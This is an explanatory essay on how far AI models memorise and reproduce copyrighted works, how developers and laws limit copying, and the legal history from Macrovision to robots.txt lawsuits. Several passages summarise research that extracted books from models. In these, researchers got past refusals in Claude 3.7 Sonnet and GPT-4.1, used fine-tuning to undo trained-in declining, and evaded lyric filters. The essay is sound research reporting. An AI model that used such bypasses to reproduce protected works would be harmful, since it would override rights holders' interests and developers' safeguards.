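A rule in robots.txt has no effect on a model that has finished training. Whether such a model can reproduce an article or a novel depends on how much of the text it memorised and what its developer has done to keep that text out of its replies.

### Measuring memorisation

The usual test takes 100 tokens in a row from a work, roughly 75 words, and gives the model the first 50. If the model continues with exactly the next 50, the likeliest explanation is that it memorised them. But a model may answer differently each time, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of the exact continuation instead of waiting for it to appear. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the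 whole continuation is the product of the 50 values for the correct tokens:

P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing all 50 correct tokens. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 about 0.5% of the time. Reaching the 0.1% threshold takes an average of about 87% per token, far more certainty than normal prose allows, since an author could usually have phrased the next thing differently.

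To measure memorisation across a whole book, the researchers moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which took about 27,000 steps for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one memorised continuation.

The researchers checked this method on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. In one novel, the most likely of about 62,000 windows had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

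Shorter passages are much less reliable evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia entries. When they asked for only ten tokens, the model correctly completed 7.5% of the passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing.

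They propose scoring each suspect passage against N similar passages that the model cannot have seen, and calculating

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. A researcher who calls a passage memorised only when the p-value is that low will wrongly flag about 1 in 1,000 unseen passages.

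On books, this comparison can detect memorisation even when the model would produce the passage less than once in a billion billion attempts. A model may therefore have memorised text that nobody could get out of it by asking. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues call a passage "extractable" only if it passes the comparison and someone could almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of tries.

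### Books in open-weight models

Researchers can read an open-weight model's probabilities directly, with no filter in the way. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked 100 of the books at random, and the other 100 included best-sellers, obscure titles and works by authors suing Meta.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The table shows one book from each extreme: the first *Harry Potter* novel, and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Each figure is the share of the book covered by continuations the model would produce with at least the probability at the top of the column.

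| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Averages conceal such differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

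Developers' choices also affected how much models memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had memorised about 6% and 4%. Meta trained both Llama models in the table on Books3, and the newer one memorised far more of *Harry Potter*.

The researchers supplied the 50 tokens before each continuation, so even where coverage is high, a reader would already need the book to extract it this way. They therefore tried a harder test for *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the novel and let it continue from its own output, using a method that looks for the most probable sequence of words. It produced almost the entire 304-page book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

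The standard test can also miss memorised text. Using 50-token prompts, it found about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B, but when researchers used 800-token prompts, the figure rose to nearly 80%.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that such experiments do not prove that the model is a copy of the book, because they depend on a determined person who already knows what to look for, whereas ordinary software can open a PDF and reproduce it exactly. They compare the experiments with studies that reconstruct pictures from brain scans, which nobody takes as proof that the brain contains a copy of the picture. The objection is fair for the *Beloved* result, where the testers supplied pages of the novel to get the next few lines, but much weaker for *Harry Potter*, where they supplied a few words and got back the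 rest.

### Books in commercial systems

Companies that sell access to their models usually hide the probabilities and add safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such systems in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The only text they supplied from each book was a short extract from its opening. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly word for word and in the right order.

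The best run with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8%, xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%. Gemini and Grok did not refuse. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers found a way around this, and GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter.

These figures show what was possible rather than what was typical. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and they generally reported the most successful run, with different settings for each system. Even so, most attempts on 13 books yielded 10% or less. Only Claude produced nearly complete books, four in all, two of which were still in copyright. GPT-4.1 may have scored low because OpenAI's safeguards worked well or because the model had memorised less, and this experiment cannot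 separate the two.

### Images, music and video

Image generators also reproduce training data. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments on diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. Carlini and colleagues extracted nearly identical copies of training images. Somepalli and colleagues compared each generated image with the closest training image and found that a small share were full or partial copies.

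Some researchers have tried to stop a model from copying training images by finding and removing the weights that trigger the copying. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that the model then no longer copies an image in response to the prompts that used to produce it, but that whether the image is gone from the model remains an open question.

Few developers of music models measure memorisation, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). One exception is YuE, an open model that turns lyrics into songs. Outside researchers have found that smaller training sets lead to more memorisation. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) cites research which found that Meta's MusicGen repeats exact or nearly exact fragments when given samples of its training music.

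*Bob's Confetti* also describes an experiment by Epple and colleagues, who hid inaudible watermarks in training audio and found that the marks reliably reappeared in the model's output. A mark in a generated song shows that the model learned from marked recordings, but the song may not copy any of them. A filter that blocked every marked output could therefore refuse a lot of original music.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes an audit of a music generator that comes with an attribution record of whose recordings each output draws on. The researchers searched the training set for close matches to each generated part and had listeners judge them. They found one part that reproduced a recording whose owners the attribution record did not name. The audit counted only copies missing from that record, so the model may have made others that the record covered.

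Developers can also try to prevent copying while the model is generating. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) proposes steering generation away from memorised sounds. According to the music tutorial, this reduced copying in an open model.

Researchers have studied video much less. A user can upload a still from a film and ask the model to animate it, so the output may contain a protected character that the model never memorised. No change to the training data would prevent that.

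### Leaving works out and removing duplicates

Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced text from only four small parts of the book. All four were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably learned these from other sources. Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on the book, had memorised most of it.

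Leaving works out of the training data was the most complete of these limits where anyone tested it. It also avoids the usual kind of false positive, because the model has no list of forbidden requests. But the model presumably learns less about the omitted books, including facts and ideas that copyright does not protect.

Removing duplicates from the training data is a milder measure. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. The most popular works are the hardest to deduplicate, because reviews, fan sites and quotation pages still repeat their best-known lines after a developer has deleted every spare copy. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found a strong correlation (0.70) across 81 books between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much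 of it models reproduced. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both widely quoted online.

### Blocking word-for-word matches

A matching filter compares a model's output with a store of existing works and blocks the output if a long enough passage matches. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that suppresses suggestions matching public code. Google uses a filter with Gemini. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with the label "RECITATION", the title of a book and the position of the matching text. This happened with *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games*, *Sapiens* and at least seven other books.

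The filter detects some copies but misses others. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues obtained more than three quarters of *Harry Potter* from the same model.

The experiments by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues were not designed to measure how often the filter blocked lawful text. The designers of any such filter have to decide how long a match must be before the filter blocks it. A ten-token threshold would catch many ordinary phrases, while a threshold of several hundred would let through a whole poem. Even a long match may be lawful if the user is quoting a review copy or correcting the proofs of their own novel. As with banknote detection, most users are not trying to copy anything, so even rare mistakes could make up a large share of refusals.

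The filter also needs a copy of everything it protects. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues infer that Google keeps the text of these books in the system that runs Gemini. Omron addressed the same problem in copiers with one pattern for every banknote, but books have no such common mark.

### Refusing named characters and artists

Checking a request for a name is easier than examining the output. Some companies check requests for artists' names, and Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues mention instructions telling models not to imitate living artists' styles.

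A name in a prompt is a poor guide to what the model will produce. Users can describe a famous character without naming it, or name one for a lawful purpose, such as a parody or a question about a film. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) point out in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that copyright protects a particular expression, not a style. Banning an artist's name therefore blocks many requests that copyright law would allow, although a company may have other reasons to do it.

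The closest tests are of lyric filters in song generators. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) cites work by Roh and colleagues, who made YuE reproduce songs by giving it the songs' exact lyrics. They also got past the lyric checks in commercial services such as Suno. According to the music tutorial, this worked because the models had linked memorised songs to patterns of sound, which a check on written words does not detect. These experiments show that the filters can miss copying, but they do not measure how many original lyrics the filters refuse.

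### Training a model to decline

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict text. In the second, often called instruction tuning or alignment, it learns to answer questions helpfully and decline some requests. Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after the second stage, which allowed Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues to compare them.

The researchers measured a different kind of coverage, the share of a book's words that appeared in runs of five or more words matching the model's output, over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The first version reached 92% and produced up to 2,680 words of a book. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to 10–25%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case novels by Haruki Murakami. Coverage of books by other authors rose again to 50–80%. Instruction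 tuning had evidently hidden much of the memorised text without removing it.

OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning as a service, so the researchers could repeat this with commercial models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of about 7% on 81 books and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, models reproduced passages of more than 460 consecutive words, and the highest coverage of a book was between 85% and 90%.

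In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the long stretches as real but rejects the coverage figures. A run of five words can easily occur by chance, and researchers normally require about 37. The prompts also contained information about each excerpt, which could have supplied some of the matching words. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 showed coverage of 20% to 51% with no run longer than 20 words. Cooper wrote the note after people preparing lawsuits asked about using the study as evidence.

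One of the study's control experiments supports Cooper's criticism. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on simple machine-written stories, which should not have made it reproduce more text from novels. Its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* still rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest run stayed at 18 words.

The current version of the study breaks down its results by the length of the matching runs. When researchers fine-tuned the models on one author and tested them on others, coverage averaged 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words fell in runs longer than 50 words. Those longer runs made up less than 3% of an average book, but GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in such runs. Fine-tuning can therefore make models reproduce large parts of some popular books, though the study's headline figures greatly exaggerate how much they reproduce of a typical one.

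Cooper also estimates that generating GPT-4o's text for the experiment cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. The fragments came out in no particular order, mixed with other text, and reassembling them would require the original, so the output is a poor substitute for buying the novel.

For ordinary users, the effect of training a model to decline depends on what they ask. In preliminary tests by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced as little as GPT-4o before fine-tuning, but it reproduced most of *Harry Potter* for Ahmed's group without refusing. Liu's group also cites a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that found very large differences in how models refuse to reproduce protected text.

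None of the extraction experiments included a set of lawful requests, so they provide no false positive rate. Researchers could measure one by asking each system for passages from out-of-copyright books, short quotations for a review and plot summaries, and counting the refusals. Ahmed and colleagues did test two public domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but they were measuring how much text they could extract, not whether refusals were justified.

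### Why near copies are harder to recognise

A filter can check for an exact copy by comparing two strings of words. To catch near copies, its designers must decide how many differences to ignore, and the number of possible variants grows very quickly as they allow more differences.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage almost word for word. For a 50-token passage and a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from the original in at most two tokens, too many to calculate the probability of each. A reliable estimate from random replies can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead follow the 20 or so most probable continuations as the model writes, then add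 up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The total is a minimum, because the search misses some variants.

An early Llama model had a 14% chance of producing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and a 36% chance when two slightly different versions also counted. OLMo 2 had memorised 1.42% of Wikipedia passages by the exact test and 2.57% when near copies counted. Some passages had no measurable chance of appearing exactly but a more than 85% chance of appearing in near-exact form. A filter that looked only for a passage's exact 50 tokens would miss those near copies.

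Software can allow for small changes in wording. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, joined matching stretches separated by a few different words before applying their 100-word minimum. But this works only if the words stay mostly the same and in the same order.

A work can also infringe copyright without sharing any long run of words with the original. Haviv and colleagues explain that novels receive "thick" protection in US law, so a heavily reworded version may still infringe if it keeps the novel's distinctive characters, relationships and plot. A news report receives "thin" protection because it consists mainly of facts, which anyone may report in other words. A filter that ignores small differences would therefore be too lenient with some retellings of novels and too strict with some news stories.

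Characters are even harder to filter, because copyright can protect a well-developed character in stories and media where it has never appeared. A filter would have to recognise the character in a new pose, a new costume or a written description, while still allowing general types that nobody owns, such as a boy wizard. Copyright does not protect style alone, so even a perfect style detector would not detect infringement.

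Courts decide such cases by asking whether the two works are substantially similar, and one US appeals court asks whether an ordinary audience would find them alike in "total concept and feel". That is a judgement about the whole work, so a programmer has no fixed threshold to set.

### A limit on probability

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a mathematical definition that does not depend on recognising copies. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never trained on the work in question. A model is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, it satisfies

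P(output | prompt) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(output | prompt)

If *k* is 100 and the safe model would produce a certain passage with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the real model can produce it with a probability of at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹²⁰. Training on the passage may have made it far more likely, but it will still never appear in practice.

The same limit applies to the combined probability of any group of outputs, so the probability of producing something substantially similar to the passage can also rise by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody has to list every near copy to apply the limit.

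Short works get much less protection. If the safe model would produce a line of verse with a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, the limit is 2²⁰, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A smaller *k* would protect the line but also restrict what the model could learn from its training data. Vyas and colleagues say the right value depends on the kind of work.

To build such a model, the developer splits the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as the safe model. The simplest version gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model has memorised a different poem and has a 50% chance of reciting it. The other model gives that poem a probability of practically zero, so the combined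 model almost never recites either.

A second version works as an output filter. An ordinary model trained on all the data drafts a reply, and the system accepts it only if the model gave it a probability no more than 2ᵏ times what each of the two models trained on half the data would give it. Otherwise, the system drafts another. Redrafting weakens the guarantee slightly. If the system accepts half the drafts, the effective *k* rises by 1. Unlike Google's filter, this version needs no library of protected books, but the developer has to train and run extra models.

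Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a model won't infringe. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, even the safe model will repeat it, so their definition allows it. They consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can meet the definition and still reproduce training data word for word. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so a user can recover up to *k* bits with each one. If *k* is 100, a passage that takes 500 bits to specify could come out in five prompts. Cohen also proves that a single prompt can be enough, even if it contains only the work's unprotected ideas. These proofs use training methods designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that the definition may still be useful in many natural settings.

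Experiments also cast doubt on the method. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator protected by it and reliably made the generator produce images that infringed on a chosen work. According to Cohen, this is good evidence against the filter version, but some uncertainty remains because they tested a modified form.

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann object that Vyas and colleagues' definition misunderstands the law, because someone who copies a work cannot excuse it by showing that they could have copied the same thing from another source. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue more broadly that copyright cannot be reduced to a guarantee about how much one item influences a model. Cohen agrees but replies that neither Cohen nor Vyas's group claims that it can. The reply is fair, because Vyas and colleagues do not present their definition as a complete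 test for infringement and discuss at length how copyright differs from privacy.

Cohen proposes a different guarantee, aimed at users who copy by accident. Under it, if a user would be very unlikely to copy a work in a "clean room", where the model has never trained on that work or anything derived from it, the same user is also unlikely to copy it with the real model. The developer can provide this guarantee through differential privacy, a way of training that adds random noise so that no single item has much influence on the result.

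But the proof works only if the training data contains no more than one item derived from each protected work. A developer would have to know which reviews, fan stories and film stills come from which originals, and remove nearly all of them. This is the same recognition problem that arises with output, and it is worst for books like *Harry Potter*, which have the most derived material and which models memorise most thoroughly.

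## Laws, agreements and lawsuits behind the limits

Toolmakers seldom gain from limiting what their customers can copy, so others have had to compel or persuade them to do it. Film companies persuaded Congress to pass a law. Central banks asked software makers for help while European officials were considering a law, and website owners relied on a custom among programmers. AI developers now face court rulings, a European code and promises they made to opponents in a lawsuit.

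### The law on video recorders

The US Congress made Macrovision's system compulsory in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of October 1998. Section 1201 of the act, which mostly concerns circumvention, forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works and forbids companies to sell devices designed mainly for that purpose.

Subsection 1201(k) goes further and regulates the design of a machine. It forbids anyone to make, import or sell a new VHS recorder that does not respond to the automatic gain control signals (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). The rule took effect in April 2000, 18 months after the act, when Macrovision's system was already 15 years old.

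A recorder could comply by detecting the signal and refusing to record, as the film industry had proposed in 1986, or by making a recording that looked "meaningfully distorted or degraded" when played back. Recorders that already spoiled copies therefore needed no new parts, but from the first day, the act forbade their makers to redesign a model so that it stopped responding to the signal.

Congress wrote a similar rule for one version of the colour stripes. Makers of Beta recorders, the old rival to VHS, were exempt until Americans bought 1,000 of them in a year. The act also exempted professional recorders and second-hand machines.

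Film companies accepted limits in return. They could use the signals against home copying only in certain cases:

| What the viewer wants to copy | May the company spoil the copy? |
|---|---|
| A free television broadcast | No |
| A film on a subscription channel | Not the viewer's own recording, but a copy of that recording |
| A pay-per-view film | Yes |
| A prerecorded tape or disc | Yes |

Macrovision had followed a similar policy since the 1980s, when Eidenberg refused to license the system to monthly pay channels. The act made that policy a rule that later managers could not drop.

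Anyone harmed by a breach can ask for damages of $200 to $2,500 for each illegal device, so a company that sold 100,000 recorders without the required response to the signals could owe between $20 million and $250 million. The same range applies to each "act" by a film company that uses the signals where the law forbids it, but the statute doesn't explain how to count acts. If one protected broadcast to a million homes is one act, the film company would risk far less than the manufacturer, unless viewers could prove larger losses.

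DVD Review's *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard* carries Macrovision's own account of the law, in which Ryan credited the film, electronics and computer industries with balancing film protection against manufacturers' freedom to develop products. He had an obvious interest in praising a law that made his invention compulsory, but manufacturers did get something valuable from it.

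Section 1201(c)(3), often called the "no mandate" clause, provides that nothing in section 1201 requires a consumer electronics, telecommunications or computing product to respond to any particular technical measure. Without this clause, any copyright owner could have invented a signal and accused every manufacturer that ignored it of circumvention. Manufacturers could not have known all the signals in advance, and some might have contradicted others.

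The clause applies only if the product does not otherwise violate the ban on circumvention devices. Some people worried that this condition was circular, since ignoring a signal might itself make a product a circumvention device. The sensible reading is that a manufacturer may ignore a signal but may not sell a product whose main purpose is to defeat it. This distinction is easy to apply to a television but hard to apply to a box that cleans up video.

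Because of the general rule, Congress needed a special rule for recorders, and it kept that rule narrow. Orrin Hatch, who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that 1201(k) covered only analogue recorders and was "entirely without prejudice to digital technologies". He also warned against treating it as a precedent for imposing technical standards on the software industry. When Macrovision wanted digital recorders to include a detector in 2003, it had to ask the manufacturers to add one.

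### The dispute over Sima's boxes

Sima Products, an Illinois company, sold boxes under names such as CopyThis! and GoDVD that customers connected between a DVD player and a recorder. The box converted the player's analogue signal to digital, which removed Macrovision's pulses, and could then convert it back to an analogue signal that any recorder could copy.

Macrovision sued Sima in June 2005, and the following April a federal judge in New York ordered Sima to stop selling the boxes while the case continued. Owen (2006), in *Macrovision v. Sima Products Corp*, found three grounds, each sufficient alone, for concluding that Sima had probably broken the ban on circumvention devices. The boxes were designed mainly for circumvention, they had little other commercial use, and Sima advertised them for that purpose on its website.

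Sima answered that people used the boxes to back up films they owned and to move home videos to disc. The boxes could also adjust colours and convert between American and European video formats, but Owen replied that neither of these other functions depended on removing the signals. Philips, which made the chip in many of the boxes, also sold a version under licence from Macrovision that recognised the signals and preserved the protection. Owen called lawful copying "no defense at all" for a company that sells such devices, because the act's exceptions for some users do not extend to manufacturers.

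Macrovision had to post a $100,000 bond to compensate Sima if the order turned out to be wrong. Owen thought Sima's possible losses were easy to calculate but Macrovision's were not, because studios paid it to prevent copying and might lose confidence if anyone could buy a way around the system.

Nine organisations, including five library associations and the EFF, supported Sima's appeal. In *Brief Amici Curiae of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, their lawyer, Band (2006), complained that Owen had not explained how the signals spoiled a copy or how the boxes removed them. Band described both, then argued that Macrovision's signals did not qualify for protection under the act and that, in any case, Sima had not circumvented them.

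Band argued that a measure that only degrades the copy does not prevent copying, since a bad copy can still infringe copyright. Macrovision's signals also worked only because of a quirk in recorders, which section 1201(k) by then forbade manufacturers to correct in analogue machines. To a digital device, the signals were only a "flag" that it could read or ignore.

Band supported this with a dispute over digital television. Congress was then considering whether to let a federal agency require televisions to obey a "broadcast flag", a mark indicating that a programme must not be passed on. If the DMCA already required devices to obey such marks, a new law would have been unnecessary. Section 1201(k) would likewise have been unnecessary if ignoring Macrovision's signals had already been illegal.

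Band also borrowed an analogy from an earlier case about printers, in which an appeals court said that a lock on a house's back door does not control access if the front door has no lock. Macrovision blocked analogue copies but not digital ones, so by this reasoning a company that makes a digital copy has not circumvented the measure against analogue copying.

The brief's last example is a photocopier that turns pages automatically. A book's binding slows copying and blurs the words near the fold, so by Owen's reasoning the machine might be a circumvention device. Libraries were using such copiers to digitise their collections. The comparison is clever but a little unfair, because nobody binds a book to prevent copying.

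Two of the nine organisations counted Sima among their members, and Sima's president sat on a board at one of them. Despite these ties, their argument is strong for recorders. A digital recorder that discards the hidden lines isn't attacking the copy protection, and Owen's suggestion that Sima should have used the licensed chip comes close to the design duty that section 1201(c)(3) rules out. The argument is weaker for Sima's own products, because the act defines circumvention to include "removing" a measure, and Sima sold a separate box whose clean output let another machine make the copy that Macrovision would have spoiled.

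According to EFF, the judge amended the ruling in May 2006, and the companies settled before the appeal was over. No appeals court ever decided whether a digital device may lawfully ignore an analogue signal, or whether a company may sell a box mainly for doing so. By then, the signal was going out of use.

### Adobe's agreement with the central banks

Companies added the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) to image software without any law requiring it. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group supplied the code free of charge from the start of 2004, according to EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004), and a few companies, including Adobe, had it earlier.

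Emails that the US government later released show how closely the banks and Adobe managed the news. On 7 January 2004 Kevin Connor of Adobe told Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada that customers had begun complaining on Adobe's forum. The banks had already given Adobe prepared answers, but mainly for journalists and telephone calls. Connor wrote his own reply for the forum and asked Wall to approve it before posting it.

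Wall passed the message on, and the next day Foster at the Federal Reserve forwarded it to colleagues and to officials at the Treasury and the Secret Service. She wrote that the situation was "unfolding much as we anticipated" and that the text Adobe planned to give customers about its product needed only small changes to fit the group's communications policy.

Connor's draft dealt with slowness and lawful uses, then with suspicion of Adobe's motives. Customers distrusted both banknote detection and activation, a check for a valid licence that Photoshop CS had also introduced. Connor described the two features as first versions with room for improvement and assured customers that Adobe had no "nefarious plans".

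Connor also argued that customers benefited. A forged note is like a hot potato, Connor wrote, because nobody compensates the last person to hold it, and that person could be a Photoshop user. This is true, but the detector in a customer's own copy protects only strangers, so the argument explains only why customers might want it in other people's software.

Customers worried more about what Adobe might block next. CRN reported complaints about censorship and fears that Adobe would extend the check to copyrighted or adult images. Stephen Burns, who led a Photoshop users' group in San Diego, objected to building the government's powers into commercial software. Connor denied that Adobe was on the way to "becoming Big Brother", but said the company might add the detector to other products. Microsoft said it had not put the code into Windows, where it could have affected every image program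 on a computer.

Among security experts, Bruce Schneier praised the technology, while Gene Spafford of Purdue University said Adobe should have told customers about it prominently. Spafford also wondered how closely the company had been allowed to examine the code, and said a suspicious person might ask "what else is it doing?" Murdoch's experiments soon showed which images the detector refused, but they could not rule out other behaviour. Spafford's objection about telling customers applied even if the code was harmless. Adobe could have announced that Photoshop checked for banknotes without revealing how.

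### The European law that never arrived

At the European Central Bank's request, the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, had been considering a law that would force companies to stop their products from copying euro notes. By May 2004 OLAF had put the plan "on ice", European Voice (2004) reported. A European Commission spokeswoman said the idea was to try voluntary agreements first and see whether they were enough. Adobe and Jasc had already signed up.

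An expert at the European Central Bank told the newspaper that the bank and the Commission still reserved the right to start legislation if the talks with industry failed. The legislation's proposed scope included equipment and software "capable of capturing images or transferring images into, or out of, computer systems", which covers almost any computer, scanner or camera phone.

In August the bank said publicly that it wanted EU rules binding manufacturers and importers, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. The same report weakened the case for urgency. Police and banks removed about 307,000 fake euro notes from circulation in the first half of 2004, slightly fewer than the 311,000 of a year earlier, and the bank itself said counterfeiting had reached a plateau.

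EDRi, a European digital-rights organisation, reported that month that officials expected to draft the law by the end of the year. It also relayed the American journalist Declan McCullagh's objection that a compulsory detector works only if users cannot change their software and its maker is subject to European law. Neither is generally true of open-source programs, whose code anyone may edit and whose developers may live anywhere. A law could have bound Adobe, which had already agreed to include the detector, but could hardly have kept it in every copy of GIMP.

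The proposal seems to have lapsed without a formal decision. The European Central Bank (2025) gave its opinion in November 2025 on a new EU programme against counterfeiting. The bank notes that the group of central banks still supports and uses counterfeit deterrence systems in response to forgers' digital equipment. None of the several amendments it proposes to the programme would place a duty on manufacturers.

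It is unclear how much effect the threat of a law had. Adobe shipped the detector before OLAF shelved the plan, so it may have known that a law was possible. But Connor wrote in emails that Adobe acted because the banks asked and it wanted to be a good corporate citizen. Adobe is also an American company, and the US government had proposed no such law. The threat may have mattered more to the companies the banks were still trying to recruit in 2004.

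### Robots.txt in court

No legislature has passed a law requiring crawlers to obey robots.txt, so publishers have tried to use the DMCA's ban on circumvention. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN, Mashable and more than 40 other publications, sued OpenAI over the copying of its articles. It alleged that GPTBot had taken pages that its robots.txt files disallowed.

Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. The act protects a measure only if visitors normally need to supply information, such as a password, or go through a process, such as decryption, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access. Stein (2025) wrote in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler that ignores the file can read the page without doing anything special.

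Stein's second reason would have defeated the claim even if robots.txt had counted as a protection. Circumvention means actively disabling something, for example by descrambling a signal or breaking into a computer, but Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI only of disregarding a request.

Ziff Davis tried again with more serious allegations. It said that OpenAI had publicly encouraged website owners to block GPTBot with robots.txt, that employees found the rules hindered their work, and that the company then reconfigured the crawler to bypass them. These allegations have not been tested at trial, and they differ from the result of the San Diego experiment, in which GPTBot obeyed robots.txt.

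Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused to allow the new claim. He reasoned that even if every allegation was true, robots.txt stopped a crawler only when the crawler's operator chose to obey it. Most reputable companies did obey it, but it was still only a request. OpenAI's alleged promise might make its conduct look worse, but it did not affect whether the file controlled access.

Ziff Davis relied on an earlier case that had gone the other way. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a Pennsylvania court treated a robots.txt file as a technical protection because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, used such files to decide what to show. The archive's software enforced the file, so it blocked users from seeing pages the owner had excluded, rather than only stating the owner's wishes. The court also warned that its finding did not apply to robots.txt in general,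 and Stein's distinction seems right.

His rulings do not make it lawful to copy whatever robots.txt forbids. Ziff Davis's main claims, that OpenAI infringed copyright by training on its articles and by reproducing them in answers, remained in the case. Losing the circumvention claim matters because it could have succeeded without a decision on whether training infringes copyright. Ziff Davis would normally have to wait until the rest of the case ends to appeal the dismissal, and other district judges are free to disagree with it.

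Publishers might also argue that a crawler's operator breaks a contract by ignoring a site's rules. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free* describes this theory as the main alternative. A contract normally needs both sides to agree, which is hard to show when a program fetches a page without reading any terms. Federal copyright law can also displace state-law claims that amount to complaints about copying. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI for that reason.

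### When a barrier does count

A website that actively blocks crawlers has a better legal position. In October 2025, the discussion site Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. It accused SerpApi of collecting snippets of Reddit posts from Google's search results and Perplexity of using them to answer questions. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, which gives automated visitors small tests, including CAPTCHA puzzles.

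In 2026 a federal court allowed most of Reddit's DMCA claims to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any human could read. The court compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for the residents of a house. Robots.txt, by contrast, only asks crawlers to stay out.

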